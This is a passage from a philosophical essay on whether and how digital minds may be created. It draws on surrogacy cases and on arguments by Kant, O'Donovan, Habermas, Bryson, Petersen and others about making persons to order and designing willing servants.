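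There is still some reason to hold the creator responsible. Suppose the couple in the hand-over case collect the mind and decide a week later not to raise it. If the condition concerned only everyone's intentions when the mind was made, the woman who made it would have done all that anyone could ask of her, which seems too lenient. A more plausible rule gives the creator a duty to see that the mind gets adequate rearing. She can fulfil this duty by finding willing and capable people, but it returns to her if they drop out. She owes the duty to the mind and can breach it years after the mind is created, whereas the rearing condition concerns only whether the act of creation enjoys special protection.

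Counting other people's intentions to rear also extends protection to some commerce. Suppose a company makes virtual friends, and a third of its customers sincerely mean to bring theirs up as a child. The company has no interest in parenthood, but it could rely on those customers' intentions as an egg donor relies on an infertile couple's. For that third of its output, a ban on production would interfere with people trying to become parents. The rearing condition can therefore protect manufacture, and it excludes the firm in the workforce case because the customers there want labour.

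That firm could hire staff to look after each copy and teach it its job, and then say that somebody was rearing every mind it made. This might be a feasible plan in O'Neill's terms, but it is doubtful in Meijers's, since employees who work shifts and then send the mind off to a customer hardly have the intimate and lasting relationship that made parenthood worth protecting. Two recent cases in California have raised a similar doubt about children looked after by paid nannies.

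### Xu Bo's petitions

In surrogacy, a woman carries a child for an intended parent, who arranges the pregnancy in order to become the child's legal parent. California lets intended parents obtain a court order establishing their parentage before the birth, and judges usually grant these petitions quickly. *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a rare refusal.

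In 2023, clerks for the Los Angeles family court judge Amy Pellman noticed Xu Bo's name on several surrogacy petitions. Xu, the founder of a Chinese video game company, was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children. The court looked further and found at least eight other children, already born or expected, all through surrogates. Pellman called him to a confidential hearing that summer, and he appeared by video from China with an interpreter.

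People who attended told the reporters that Xu said he hoped for 20 or so American-born children, and that he wanted boys, whom he considered superior, to take over his business. He said nannies in nearby Irvine were looking after several of the children while they waited for travel papers, and that he had not met them yet because work had been busy. The same people said Pellman regarded surrogacy as a way of helping people build families, and that what Xu described did not seem like parenting. She turned him down, which left the children's legal status unresolved.

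All of this comes from unnamed people who attended a closed hearing. The court would not comment, and a representative of Xu's company told the Journal that "much of what you described is untrue" without saying which parts. Later events are even less clear. Observador's *Elites chinesas usam gestação de substituição nos EUA* (2025) reports that a social media account linked to Xu claimed in 2024 that he had won his American cases and recovered some of the children. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Billionaire With 100+ US‑Born Surrogate Children Has Parental Petition Denied* reports doubts about the supposedly successful appeal.

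It is also unclear how many children Xu has. The company has said that a little over 100 were born through American surrogacy, while his former partner has alleged that the number may be as high as 300. IBTimes Australia's *California Surrogate Learns From CBS News She's Carrying Child for Billionaire*, an account of a CBS News investigation from September 2026, reports that Xu says he has custody of 12 children born through surrogacy in the United States. The former partner says she is raising 11 of his children. The same account describes a surrogate who was about 12 weeks pregnant when journalists told her that leaked documents named Xu as the intended father. She knew the client as a single father who wanted a bigger family, and when she asked, she had learned that nearly two dozen women were carrying children for him. If the documents are right, Xu continued with his plans after Pellman's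 refusal.

Pellman's reported reasoning resembles the rearing condition, but she used it to decide who the legal parent of certain children would be. The pregnancies were already under way, and Xu had reproduced by any biological definition. Nathan Zhang, who runs fertility clinics with wealthy Chinese clients, applied something closer to a test before conception. He told Long and colleagues that when a man wanted more than 200 children at once, he asked how the man planned to raise them, got no answer, and refused to take him on.

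### The Arcadia children

The other case began in May 2025, when Silvia Zhang, who has no reported relation to the clinic owner, took her two-month-old son to hospital with bleeding in his brain and the doctors called the police. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Parents from Arcadia surrogacy mansion arrested on child abuse conspiracy charges* (2026), officers found 15 children in the mansion in Arcadia, California, that she shared with her husband, Guojun Xuan. Almost all were between one and three years old, and six live-in nannies looked after them. The authorities found six more children elsewhere and took all 21 into care. Surrogates had carried nearly all of them.

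The New Yorker's *The Fate of Twenty-One Los Angeles Siblings* (May 2026) reports that surrogates in several states had since given birth to six more of the couple's children, who were also in foster care. CBC Network, which campaigns against surrogacy, relays The New Yorker's report that a Los Angeles dependency court, which handles child protection, ruled against returning the original 21 to the couple. They are expected to go to guardians or to the foster families who adopt them. The hearings were closed, so the public has not seen the court's full reasons. Separate disputes over the younger children reached courts in other states. CBS News reported that the couple were fighting for custody across four states and suing some of the surrogates, two of whom wanted custody of the children they had carried.

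The criminal case is at a much earlier stage, and no court has tried the charges. Boston 25 News' *California couple arrested on child abuse charges in horrifying surrogacy probe* (2026) reports that deputies arrested the couple on October 6, 2026, on charges that include child abuse and conspiracy to commit it. Prosecutors allege that nannies beat the children daily while the couple watched on surveillance cameras and sometimes laughed. They say one video shows Xuan telling a nanny to hit a child harder. Xuan and Zhang pleaded not guilty. Their lawyer, Mitchell Krems, denies that Xuan beat anyone, blames the nannies, and says Xuan dismissed the nanny concerned. The judge set bail at $20 million each, with home detention and an order not to visit the children.

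It is not known why the couple wanted so many children. The district attorney, Nathan Hochman, said that their motives and the parentage of each child were still under investigation. Some surrogates suspected that the couple were selling babies, which Zhang denied. In The New Yorker's *A wealthy couple obtained dozens of children through surrogates*, she tells one surrogate, "We want to be the family here." Krems has said that Xuan wanted to raise children who would contribute to society. He also claimed that the authorities are targeting Xuan for exercising a constitutional right to a large family, according to Slovenske novice's *Kaj se je dogajalo za zidovi razkošnega dvorca*, which draws on CBS News.

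### Number, motive and care

The number of children made the Arcadia case famous, but it probably isn't why the couple lost them. The police came because a baby had a head injury, and they would have come for an only child with the same injury. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on surrogacy, and the Californian rules that Boston 25 News describes concern lawyers and written contracts, not family size. The couple's motive can't explain much either if investigators still don't know what it was. The remaining explanation is how the children were cared for. This fits even the six younger babies, who were not in the house when the police first came, because a child protection agency can act on what it believes about the parents.

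Xu's case is harder to interpret because all three features were present. The number of children brought him to the clerks' attention. His motive was unappealing, particularly the preference for boys, but wanting an heir is one of the oldest reasons for having a child, and no Californian official asks couples who conceive through sex whether they want a son to take over the family business. Nobody reported that the nannies in Irvine were treating the children badly. Pellman seems to have been troubled mainly by Xu's own absence from the children's lives, which he gave no sign of changing.

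Absence alone would be a poor reason to refuse anyone. A sailor may not meet his daughter until she is six months old, but he is still her father and may intend to be a good one. Xu's absence was more telling because of the number of children involved and his motive for having them. A parent who spent ten hours a day on 100 children could give each one only six minutes. And a man who is too busy to meet several of his first dozen children, and who wants them chiefly as successors, will probably not become an attentive father to the twentieth.

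Number also matters directly if Meijers is right that the claim to a further child is weaker than the claim to a first. Robertson was less definite. In 2008 he treated even twins as raising a question about whether reproductive freedom covers how many children one has at one time, and in his paper on cloning he thought that limits on the number of clones might be reasonable for fertile users. Neither writer gives a number at which having children stops being reproduction. It would be odd if there were one, because a couple with twelve children whom they know and love are still a family, and a single neglected child has been let down just as badly as one of twenty neglected children.

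For digital minds, this suggests that lawmakers should not treat the number of copies, 10,000 in the workforce case, as decisive in itself. The number is good evidence that no one person will bring up every copy, but a firm that made only one worker and had just as little interest in raising it would also fail the rearing condition. The Arcadia case also shows that a declared intention can be weak evidence of a real one. Xuan and Zhang told surrogates that they wanted to complete or enlarge their family, and that statement was enough to start some twenty pregnancies. If a company only had to declare that somebody would rear each mind, it could make the same declaration for all 10,000 copies.

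## The view that persons should not be made as products

A company that designed minds to order could satisfy the rearing condition by finding each of them a good home. Some philosophers and theologians would still object, because they think it is wrong to make a person to a specification, however well the person is treated afterwards. Most of them were writing about human embryos, and they disagree about why it is wrong. The reason might be the maker's control over what the person will be like, the inequality this control creates, or the attitude of someone who orders a person much as they would order a car. The answer matters for digital minds because a retired teacher who trains one at home may have as much control over it as a firm would, but a very different attitude.

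### Kant on why a child is not a product

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the argument in section 28 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), his treatise on law and property. He was explaining why parents have to look after their children, and he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A child is a person, which means a being with freedom.
2. Nobody can conceive how a physical process could produce a free being.
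3. So, for practical purposes, we have to think of procreation as bringing a person into the world without that person's consent, on the parents' own initiative.
4. Parents therefore owe it to the child to make it content with its condition, as far as they can.
5. They may not destroy the child as if they had made it and owned it, or abandon it to chance.

Anti-natalists treat a child's inability to consent to being born as a reason not to have children. Kant did not object to creating free beings, but he concluded that parents take on an obligation to the child. He thought a maker does wrong by regarding a free being as their property and acting accordingly.

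Kant would probably not have concluded that a digital mind is a product just because engineers built it and could in principle trace every step of its workings. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he wrote that if we knew enough about a man's character and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse, and he would still be free. Kant looked instead to whether someone can recognise that they ought to do something. A digital mind that could do this would have the same claim to count as free, even if its creator had a complete record of its training.

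If Kant's argument extends to such minds, it would cover even a mind that began existence as a competent adult, which O'Neill's duty to arrange rearing might not, because Kant's duty rests partly on the missing consent. He added in the next section that parents cannot claim back the cost of bringing up a child who has reached adulthood, and can hope only for gratitude. By the same reasoning, a firm that had spent $50 million training a mind could not make it work to repay the money.

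### Begotten, not made

In *Begotten or Made?*, the Anglican theologian O'Donovan (2022) objects to the making itself. The book, first published in 1984, collects lectures he gave in London while a government committee under Mary Warnock was considering IVF (in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body). Its title comes from the Nicene Creed, which describes the Son of God as "begotten, not made". The bishops who wrote the creed meant that the Son was of the same being as the Father. They relied on the ordinary contrast between begetting children, who are like their parents, and making things such as tables, which are unlike their makers.

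According to O'Donovan, someone who makes a table, a lecture or a symphony determines what it is, so the maker's will is "the law of its being". Such a thing can give its maker great satisfaction but can never be a companion. Parents determine what their child is only by being human themselves, and they can have a fellowship with the child "based on radical equality". Making a person is therefore wrong, in his view, because the maker's control creates inequality between them.

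This theological argument has a complication, which he acknowledges. Christians believe that God made every human being, so being made cannot by itself prevent people from being equals. They are equals partly because none of them made the others. Someone with no religious belief could accept this and conclude that no person should stand to another as a creator stands to a creature. On that principle, 10,000 copies of a digital mind could be one another's equals but not the equals of the people who designed them.

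He did not object to all technology in reproduction. He distinguished between using technique to assist procreation and turning procreation into a technical operation, and he thought the difference lay largely in how people think. In a technological culture, as he described it, people treat everything they do as a kind of making, so that even love becomes a matter of "building a successful relationship".

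Chance is one of his main signs that people are begetting a child and not making one. In a passage from his last chapter, quoted in Mars Hill Audio's *Against hacking babies*, he says that when we leave something to randomness, we admit that we could direct events but not direct them well. IVF worried him partly because it removes much of this chance. Clinics implant more than one embryo to improve the odds, and he thought that fitting fertilisation into an efficient administrative system, more than anything else, made it a form of production.

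His strongest claim is that "when we start making human beings we necessarily stop loving them", which Smith and Spencer quote in *Begotten or Made?*, a review that shares the book's title. He was discussing embryos of deliberately uncertain status. The claim is easy to believe of a researcher who makes such embryos, but much harder to believe of a couple who have spent years trying for a baby.

### Making to order

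*Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, explains more precisely what manufacture is. The Council advised the US government, and its report opposes cloning as a way of having children. The report concedes that cloned children would not come out of factories, but it counts them as manufactured because someone would have brought them into being to match a genetic pattern chosen in advance. This argument does not depend on cloning being new, so Brock's defence of new methods does not answer it.

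The Council thought cloning would let parents decide what kind of child to have, as well as whether to have one, and so would extend the power of one generation over the next. Its members said they objected to control of the whole genotype and to producing children "to selected specifications", but not to artificial technique as such or to genetic treatment for disease. They argued that children made this way would lack the equality with their parents that begotten children have, and would be subordinate to them.

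The report argues from control to inequality, but it also objects to the attitudes that cloning would encourage. It accepts that a family might love a cloned child, yet holds that the practice would teach people to receive the next generation with less gratitude and surprise, and that parents might come to think "quality control" appropriate. It also says that the moral harm to society could be serious even if cloning were rare.

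Quality control is already routine in software, where a developer who dislikes how a trained system turned out can delete it and start again. If the system was a digital mind, the developer has ended someone's existence for not meeting a standard. A household creator such as the retired teacher might do the same, discarding six versions before she got one whose company she enjoyed. Anyone who cared about those six would take little comfort in her affection for the one she kept.

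The Council also held that someone can suffer an injustice without being harmed. The manufacture argument depends on this claim because of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that an act harms someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. A mind designed to love bookkeeping may have a pleasant life, and if its maker had chosen a very different design, a different mind would probably have existed instead. The mind could still object that its maker had no right to decide what it would love, even though it can hardly complain that the design left it worse off.

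### Designer and designed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to explain that complaint without relying on religion. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he considered parents who choose a child's genes to give it particular talents. Parents also shape children by bringing them up, and a pushy father can do more damage than a gene for musical ability, but Habermas argued that children can contest their upbringing. A girl whose father wants her to be a violinist can tell him at fifteen that she hates the violin, and as an adult she can reject his reasons. She cannot contest her genes in this way, because her father chose them before she existed and neither of them can reverse the choice.

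Habermas thought that being designed may leave the daughter unable to regard herself as the sole author of her life, and that she and her designer can never be equals, because one made an irreversible decision about the other. He made an exception for preventing grave disease, where parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree. On his account the wrong is inequality, which doesn't depend on the designer's attitude. A father who loved his daughter could still have put her in this position.

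Habermas's argument may be weaker for digital minds in one respect and stronger in another. Nobody can choose a different genome after growing up, but a digital mind might be able to change its own values or ask somebody to retrain it. A creator who guaranteed this would remove part of what Habermas found objectionable. But a designer of minds might also choose how the mind judges its own design, whereas the father who chose genes for music did not choose whether his daughter would resent him for it. If the teacher made a mind that loved mathematics and disliked questioning that love, it could be allowed to change itself but never want to.

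Assumed consent becomes unreliable for the same reason. We can probably assume that any mind would agree to be free of constant pain. But a mind built to love customers would agree to having been built that way, and a company could cite such agreement to defend almost any design.

### Bryson's argument from ownership

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar prohibition without saying anything about begetting, and without needing to show that design is wrong in itself. Her target is what happens to manufactured things under the law and in the market. In an update to a blog post in March 2016, she condensed the argument of her earlier chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves", and it can be set out like this:

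1. If people manufacture something, they will own it.
2. Nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being to whom we owe moral consideration.
3. Therefore people should not manufacture moral subjects.
4. Intelligence, in the simple sense of connecting perception to action, does not make something a moral subject.
5. So people can build useful robots that lack the traits of moral subjects, and those are the robots they should build.

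The title of Joanna Bryson's chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves" has misled many people. She meant that robots should be things that can't be wronged by being owned. She later stopped using the phrase in her talks because she came to think that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history. She treats the artificial people in the play *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* as modified clones, and says that owning them would be unethical.

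Nearly everyone who discusses the topic accepts that nobody should own a moral subject, at least where that subject is a person. The premise that we will own whatever we manufacture is more doubtful. Bryson calls it "a political and economic reality", so she is predicting what people will do rather than claiming that makers deserve to own what they make.

Making something is neither necessary nor sufficient for owning it. An IVF clinic combines the egg and sperm, grows the embryo and charges for its services, but it does not own the child. In the American South before the Civil War, the law made an enslaved woman's baby the property of her owner, who in most cases had no part in making the baby. Legislators and judges decide what people may own, and they can decide differently. If making something were enough to own it, parents would own their children and could sell or abandon them, as a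 few libertarians have pointed out. John Locke avoided this conclusion by holding that parents rule children for the children's good, and that God is the children's real maker.

Kant's treatise contains another alternative to ownership. He thought owners could dispose of their property at will, so only physical things to which nobody has a direct personal obligation could rightfully be owned, and a person could not. But he gave parents a right to keep a child in their household, somewhat as one possesses a thing, while treating the child as a person. They could bring back a runaway but not sell the child. Kant put wives and servants in the same category, which is a good reason not to adopt it. But modern guardianship also gives adults authority over a child without making the child their property, and a legislature could create something similar for digital minds.

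The premise is fairly strong as a forecast, though. A company that trains a system today normally owns the resulting file and often the computers it runs on. If officials doubted whether the system was a moral subject, they would probably let the company keep ownership. Even a legally free mind would need hardware and electricity, so it might depend on its former owner to keep running.

The forecast is also a problem for the household. Under present property law, the teacher's digital daughter would be a file on the teacher's computer. Creditors could take the computer if the teacher went bankrupt, and a nephew who had never met the mind might inherit it if she died. The teacher would not regard herself as an owner or treat the mind as a product, but the nephew would not have to do the same. Bryson's argument therefore applies even when the maker's attitude is blameless.

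The argument supports a more conditional conclusion than Bryson's, that people should not make moral subjects while the law would treat them as property. If a government reliably freed every digital mind at the moment of its creation, the ownership argument would no longer apply. Many firms would then lose interest, since they would be paying to train workers who could leave on the first day, but the teacher might carry on. Such a law would stop much of the production that worries Bryson while still letting people who wanted offspring create them.

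Her advice to build only robots that lack the traits of moral subjects also assumes that designers can tell which traits those are. A company could try to follow her advice and still make a moral subject by accident. Under her second premise, nobody should own that robot, so the company would need the kind of alternative arrangement that she treats as unrealistic in her first premise.

### Children of the laboratory

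IVF is the most obvious counterexample to the bioethical arguments. Technicians make an embryo in a dish, on a schedule, for paying customers, and the resulting child is everyone's equal. Nobody thinks the millions of people born through IVF are unequal to others, as they would be if technical making destroyed equality.

The President's Council anticipated the objection. It replied that in IVF an egg and a sperm still combine in a way that nobody controls, so the child comes from the same mysterious process as its parents did and does not inherit the exact genetic makeup of either. IVF assists the process without determining its result. This reply is good but limited. It fits O'Donovan's distinction between assisting procreation and replacing it, although he was more troubled by IVF than the Council was. Smith and Spencer think O'Donovan's argument may not rule out every use of IVF.

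But the reply works only if the wrong lies in control rather than technique, and that view has the same difficulty. If a couple cloned the husband, the boy would be a human being with the same rights as his classmates, whatever his parents had selected. The Council surely did not mean that he would have less dignity than his classmates. When it wrote that made children stand beneath their makers, the most charitable reading is that the makers have put themselves above someone who is in fact their equal. A woman who opens her adult son's letters wrongs him in this general way, but treating him as her inferior does not make him one.

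On this reading, IVF is not a counterexample to the argument, because most IVF parents have not tried to decide what their child will be like. The argument is also then about how makers regard and treat the people they make, which is closer to Kant's position than to the claim that equality depends on how a person came into existence.

### How much design is too much

Design also comes in degrees. People pick sperm donors by height and education, and some clinics let them choose a child's sex. The Council mentions advertisements offering large sums to egg donors with high scores on college entrance tests. It calls embryo screening and sex selection signs of an "only conditional acceptance" of children, but adds that they "pale in comparison" with cloning.

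Measuring design by the share of the genome that parents choose gives strange results. A couple who clone the husband choose nearly every gene but may have no idea what most of them do. A couple who alter one gene in the hope of a more obedient child choose far less, yet most people would find their act more sinister. The same problem arises with digital minds, since a person who copies a file determines everything about the new mind without designing any of it.

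Chance is not a reliable measure either. Developers usually begin training a system from random numbers, and the result often surprises them, so even the firm leaves a good deal to luck. But it could train twenty minds this way and keep the one that customers liked best. This would hardly reassure O'Donovan, because for him the value of chance lay in people's willingness to accept what it brings, and a firm that chooses among the results has not shown that willingness.

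The best reply to the objection from degrees is that a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs make a beard, but some men clearly have one. Screening an embryo for Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, lies near one end of the scale. Making a mind that wants above all to answer a particular company's telephones lies near the other. Habermas's account suggests what the scale should measure, namely how far the maker has settled questions that the mind could otherwise have settled for itself. By that measure, giving a mind a good memory and wide curiosity is a mild form of design, while giving it a fixed devotion to its owner is an extreme one. (Defenders of designed servants think that even this can be acceptable.)

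### Minds that nobody can beget

The most serious objection to this view is that all digital minds are made. Human parents can choose between begetting a child and designing one, but an engineer can create a digital mind only by making it. If making a person is wrong in itself, then the teacher does wrong too, however gently she raises the mind she makes. If she does nothing wrong, then what the firm does wrong must be something other than making a person.

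A follower of O'Donovan could accept that nobody should make a digital person. This position is consistent, and such a ban would be less of a sacrifice than a similar ban on human reproduction, since people who may not create digital minds can still have children. But if somebody broke the ban, O'Donovan's claim that what people make is "not fit to take its place alongside mankind in fellowship" would give unscrupulous owners an excuse to treat the digital person as property, which is what opponents of manufacture want to prevent.

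His follower can answer that a wrongful act doesn't lower the standing of the person who results from it. A child conceived through rape has the same standing as any other child, though the rape was a terrible wrong. In the same way, it could be wrong to make a digital person and equally wrong to treat that person afterwards as less than an equal. I think this is the best defence of a complete ban, but it requires giving up the idea that makers and the persons they make cannot be equals, and without that idea it is no longer clear what the teacher did wrong.

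The other option is to say that the wrong lies in how the maker regards and treats the mind. On this view, the teacher can make a mind without wronging it if she leaves it able to disagree with her, accepts what it turns out to be, and arranges for it to go free. The firm in the workforce case does none of these things. In the hand-over case, much would depend on whether the couple asked for a child or sent a list of requirements.

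On this reading, the objection to making persons as products still differs from the rearing condition. Suppose a company meets the rearing condition by selling virtual friends only to customers who will bring them up. Each customer first fills in a form specifying the friend's temperament, opinions and degree of affection for the buyer. Habermas would object to the form even if the company charged nothing, because the customers have decided in advance how much the friend will love them.

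## The view that a person may be made in order to serve

*The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends building artificial persons who want, by design, to do work that humans find unpleasant or inconvenient. Someone made to love laundry would spend her days doing it, and Petersen finds no one who is wronged by this, even though her makers chose her desires in advance. He assumes that she has full moral standing, that nobody may own her, and that enslaving her would be wrong.

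Petersen holds that slavery involves forcing someone to work against their will. A willing servant, an artificial person designed to want to serve, works because she wants to. Petersen limits his defence to servants who have wanted the work for as long as they have existed. An engineer who rewired an accountant to enjoy ironing would wrong her, because she had other plans.

That limit matters because Caviola and Saad's respondents expected training to produce the first digital minds, and training changes a system's behaviour gradually. If a person already exists partway through, the rest of the training alters that person's desires, which Petersen rules out. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, mentions this possibility but sets it aside, as most of the debate does. A firm that wanted to rely on Petersen's argument would have to show that no person existed until the desires were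 in place.

### Where anyone's desires come from

Petersen starts with retrievers, which people bred to fetch, partly for their own convenience. The dogs obviously enjoy fetching, and throwing a stick for one doesn't wrong it. Petersen thinks it would still not be wrong to let the dog fetch if we could make it as clever as a person without changing this desire. He understands intelligence as skill in adapting to one's goals, and this skill doesn't determine what the goals are. An artificial person might find the trouble humans take to make tea as odd as we find a passion for clean sheets.

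*Designing People to Serve* (Petersen 2011) develops the comparison with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which has buttons for making different kinds of people to order. One button combines a couple's DNA and produces an ordinary baby. Another makes a robot with roughly human interests. Later buttons make someone who finds tobacco unappealing or loves mathematics, someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy, and finally someone who loves doing laundry. Petersen challenges his opponents to identify the first button that nobody should press and explain why.

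Petersen expects many people to object to the buttons that alter desires, because they think a person with engineered desires isn't free. He answers that nobody chooses their own starting desires. Evolution gave humans their appetite for food, and parents and teachers work hard to make children like vegetables and music, usually with general approval. He finds it odd to condemn a designer for producing the same tastes in another way.

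Petersen also imagines humans evolving, over hundreds of millions of years, to be born with a much stronger love of art. Those people would be as free as we are. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact physical duplicate of one of them today. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, then freedom depends on how someone came into existence, which he finds hard to believe.

Petersen also thinks a servant could change her mind. Gandhi decided through reasoning to stop eating, and someone who loved laundry as much as we love food might decide in the same way to stop doing it. Forcing her to continue would then be slavery. She could leave the family that had paid for her, because they would never have owned her. Petersen compares their payment to the fee that parents pay an obstetrician. He even thinks that if nudity became fashionable and left no washing to do, people would have to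 give his servants needlessly dirty clothes to wash.

The comparison with genes and upbringing supports the claim that a servant could be as free in her own mind as anyone else, but it gives less support to the claim that her maker did nothing wrong. Suppose two men are stuck on neighbouring islands, one because of a storm and the other because somebody marooned him there to guard a cargo. Their situations are the same, but only the second man has been wronged. Evolution has no purpose in shaping us, and parents who teach a child to love music don't usually plan to make money from the child's playing, but a company that designs a launderer does plan to profit from her work. Petersen can reply that the marooned man wanted to leave and the launderer does not, but the company arranged for her not to want to, and that matters a good deal.

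### The life she could not have had

Critics of designed servants often object that if making them is acceptable, then breeding human servants, as in *Brave New World*, must be acceptable too. Petersen agrees that breeding humans for menial work seems repulsive. But he argues that moral theories either fail to explain why it is wrong or explain it in a way that doesn't apply to robots. A follower of Aristotle, for example, could say that the breeders deprive humans of their natural way of flourishing, which is something robots don't have.

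The explanation Petersen takes most seriously is that servants would have poor lives. The utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool, and a person who spends her life doing laundry looks like the fool. Petersen replies that Mill judges which of two pleasures is better by what people prefer after trying both, and the launderer might try Shakespeare and prefer the laundry. She might also want both, and listen to Mahler after a day of washing. Some service is also not menial, since many human nannies find looking after children deeply fulfilling.

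Even if her life is worse than a sculptor's, the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that her maker harmed her, since pressing the sculptor button would have produced somebody else.

Petersen illustrates the problem with the story of Rumpelstiltskin. A miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin in return for his help, which leads to her marrying the king. Without the promise she would not have married him, and any child she had would have been a different child. So if life with Rumpelstiltskin is worth living, her firstborn cannot say that the promise left him worse off, because without it he would never have existed. Yet almost everyone thinks she did something wrong.

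Petersen still finds it plausible that an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being than the alternative, even if it makes no particular person worse off. Someone who could make either a sculptor or a launderer, but not both, might therefore do wrong by making the launderer. But if the choice is between the launderer and nobody, making her only adds a happy life to the world. Petersen argues that if it were wrong to add a decent life because better lives are possible, every dolphin's birth would make the world a little worse, and only people likely to have the most fortunate children should have any.

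Petersen admits this part of his case is uncertain. If adding modest but happy lives never makes things worse, it is hard to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Petersen knows of no good solution.

Whether a firm is adding a life or choosing a worse one over a better one depends on whether its hardware has room for both. A company with room for 10,000 minds that fills its machines with minds that do laundry has chosen them over 10,000 possible sculptors. By Petersen's reasoning, this could be wrong. The company would answer that nobody pays for the sculptors, so without the laundry workers the machines would sit idle or run ordinary software. This may be true, but the defence then rests on the company's own unwillingness to pay for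 better lives.

### The nanny who begs to work

The philosopher Mark Walker argued in 2006 that making willing servants deprives them of autonomy and harms them. His example, which Petersen quotes, is the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your children, Jack and Jill. As soon as someone switches it on, it hurries to your house and begs for the job. Walker called it a "happy slave" and thought its makers had robbed it of "the ability to decide and execute a life plan of its own choosing".

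The nanny never had another life plan for anyone to take, so "robbed" is not quite the right word. Petersen himself replies that what someone wants has no bearing on how freely she pursues it, so a person who longs to sculpt and a person who longs just as strongly to look after Jack and Jill are equally free. He suspects that people see the nanny as less free because they can't imagine wanting what she wants, and because her desire so obviously suits somebody else.

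Immanuel Kant held that nobody should use a person merely as a means, and the family might seem to do this to the nanny. Petersen answers that people use one another all the time without wrongdoing. A customer uses a shopkeeper to get bread, and the shopkeeper uses the customer to get money. The family likewise uses the nanny, but she gets what she wants too.

This is a good answer on autonomy, but it doesn't solve a problem about harm that Walker's example raises. A human nanny can move on to another family, and someone designed to do laundry can be given more shirts to wash, but a nanny designed to care above all about Jack and Jill will lose her purpose when they grow up, in about fifteen years. Petersen says it would be wrong to design someone for a predictably miserable life, so by his own standards the Mary Poppins 3000 may be unacceptable unless her makers leave her able to love other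 children.

He also considers the worry that people who grow used to willing servants will become callous towards everyone else. He doubts it, because people who know someone who likes haggis don't assume that everybody does. This analogy is slightly weak, because employers have often found it convenient to believe that their workers were content, and people have no financial incentive to believe that others like haggis. Petersen himself raised a similar concern in 2007, warning that people would have strong incentives to convince themselves that robot servitude was acceptable and should leave a wide margin for error.

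### The designer's attitude

Chomanski, whose parity argument defends the creation of some artificial minds, argued in 2019 that making minds designed to serve is wrong because their designers display the vice of manipulativeness. He held this view while granting that such servants might benefit society overall and that, on some accounts of autonomy, they would be fully autonomous.

Chomanski took his idea of manipulativeness from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who describes a manipulative person as someone too ready to arrange other people's choices. Designers who give a servant an overwhelming desire to serve have decided what she will do with her life, although she could think about that herself. They are manipulative even if she later defies them. Chomanski's intuition was that building a mind that chose service in only 80 cases out of 100 would still be manipulative. He didn't know how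 far the figure would have to fall before the objection no longer applied, and he accepted that any threshold might be arbitrary.

The non-identity problem does not affect this argument, since Chomanski does not claim that the servant would have been better off otherwise. But it is hard to say how much arranging is too much. A designer has to give a mind some desires, or it will never do anything, and whatever desires he picks will influence how it lives. Chomanski answers that an overwhelming desire for one kind of life leaves the mind almost no choice.

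In a paper that appeared online in 2022, the philosopher Maciej Musiał accepted Chomanski's argument and thought it applied to far more than servants. Chomanski had argued that companies might, for profit, make artificial workers who like work moderately, have interests outside it, and are free to resign. Musiał thought the designers of such workers would still be manipulative, though less so. Parents can respect a child's ability to reason by persuading her and explaining things to her, but a designer can't persuade someone who doesn't exist yet, so he installs the desire.

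Musiał saw only two ways for a designer to avoid manipulativeness. The designer can give the mind no inborn desires, apart from any that every person must have, or let an unpredictable random procedure choose them. Either way, the mind must be able to revise its desires later, and the designer gives up the kind of control that makes creation resemble manufacture. Even a designer who excluded a taste for cruelty would be manipulative, although Musiał allowed that preventing suffering might justify the manipulation. He thought minds with random desires would have a place in people's lives similar to that of other human beings, and he quoted Walker's hope that people would make artificial minds in order to love them, as they do with children.

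Musiał probably extends the charge of excessive control too far. If it covers preventing a mind from loving cruelty, it is hard to see what moderate control would be. His contrast with parents is also less sharp than he suggests. Parents stop a one-year-old from biting without reasoning with her, and explain when she is old enough to understand. They may differ from the makers of a servant because they expect her to argue back one day and will take some notice when she does. A retired teacher who gave her digital mind an initial liking for mathematics could do the same. If a firm made that liking overwhelming, the mind would probably raise few objections for the firm to consider.

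### Bales on autonomy

Bales thinks the servant herself has a complaint. He considers the most favourable case he can construct, in which the servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and may leave at any time. They have wanted to serve from the beginning and want nothing else, which makes them narrower than Petersen's launderer, who also likes Mahler.

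Bales takes autonomy to be appropriate self-government. He assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relations with other people, as it does for someone in slavery or a controlling marriage, and that it also depends on how she came to have her desires. Many philosophers share these assumptions, and others dispute them. Bales supports the second with a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed, and thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her and gives her much the same psychology as Ann. Afterwards, it seems that only Ann governs herself.

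This contradicts Petersen's claim that two identical people must be equally free, and much of his disagreement with Bales is about that claim. Mele's story doesn't settle it, because the dean overrode a character Beth already had, and Petersen agrees that such rewiring is wrong. To refute Petersen, Bales needs a case in which no existing character was overridden.

Bales gives two reasons for thinking that willing servants lack autonomy. The first is that all the wishes of the purest kind of servant come from someone else's. She wants to vacuum a room, for example, only because some human wants it clean. Bales compares her with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though even the wife has some wishes of her own. Bales thinks that living as the servant does shows a lack of self-respect,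 which autonomy requires.

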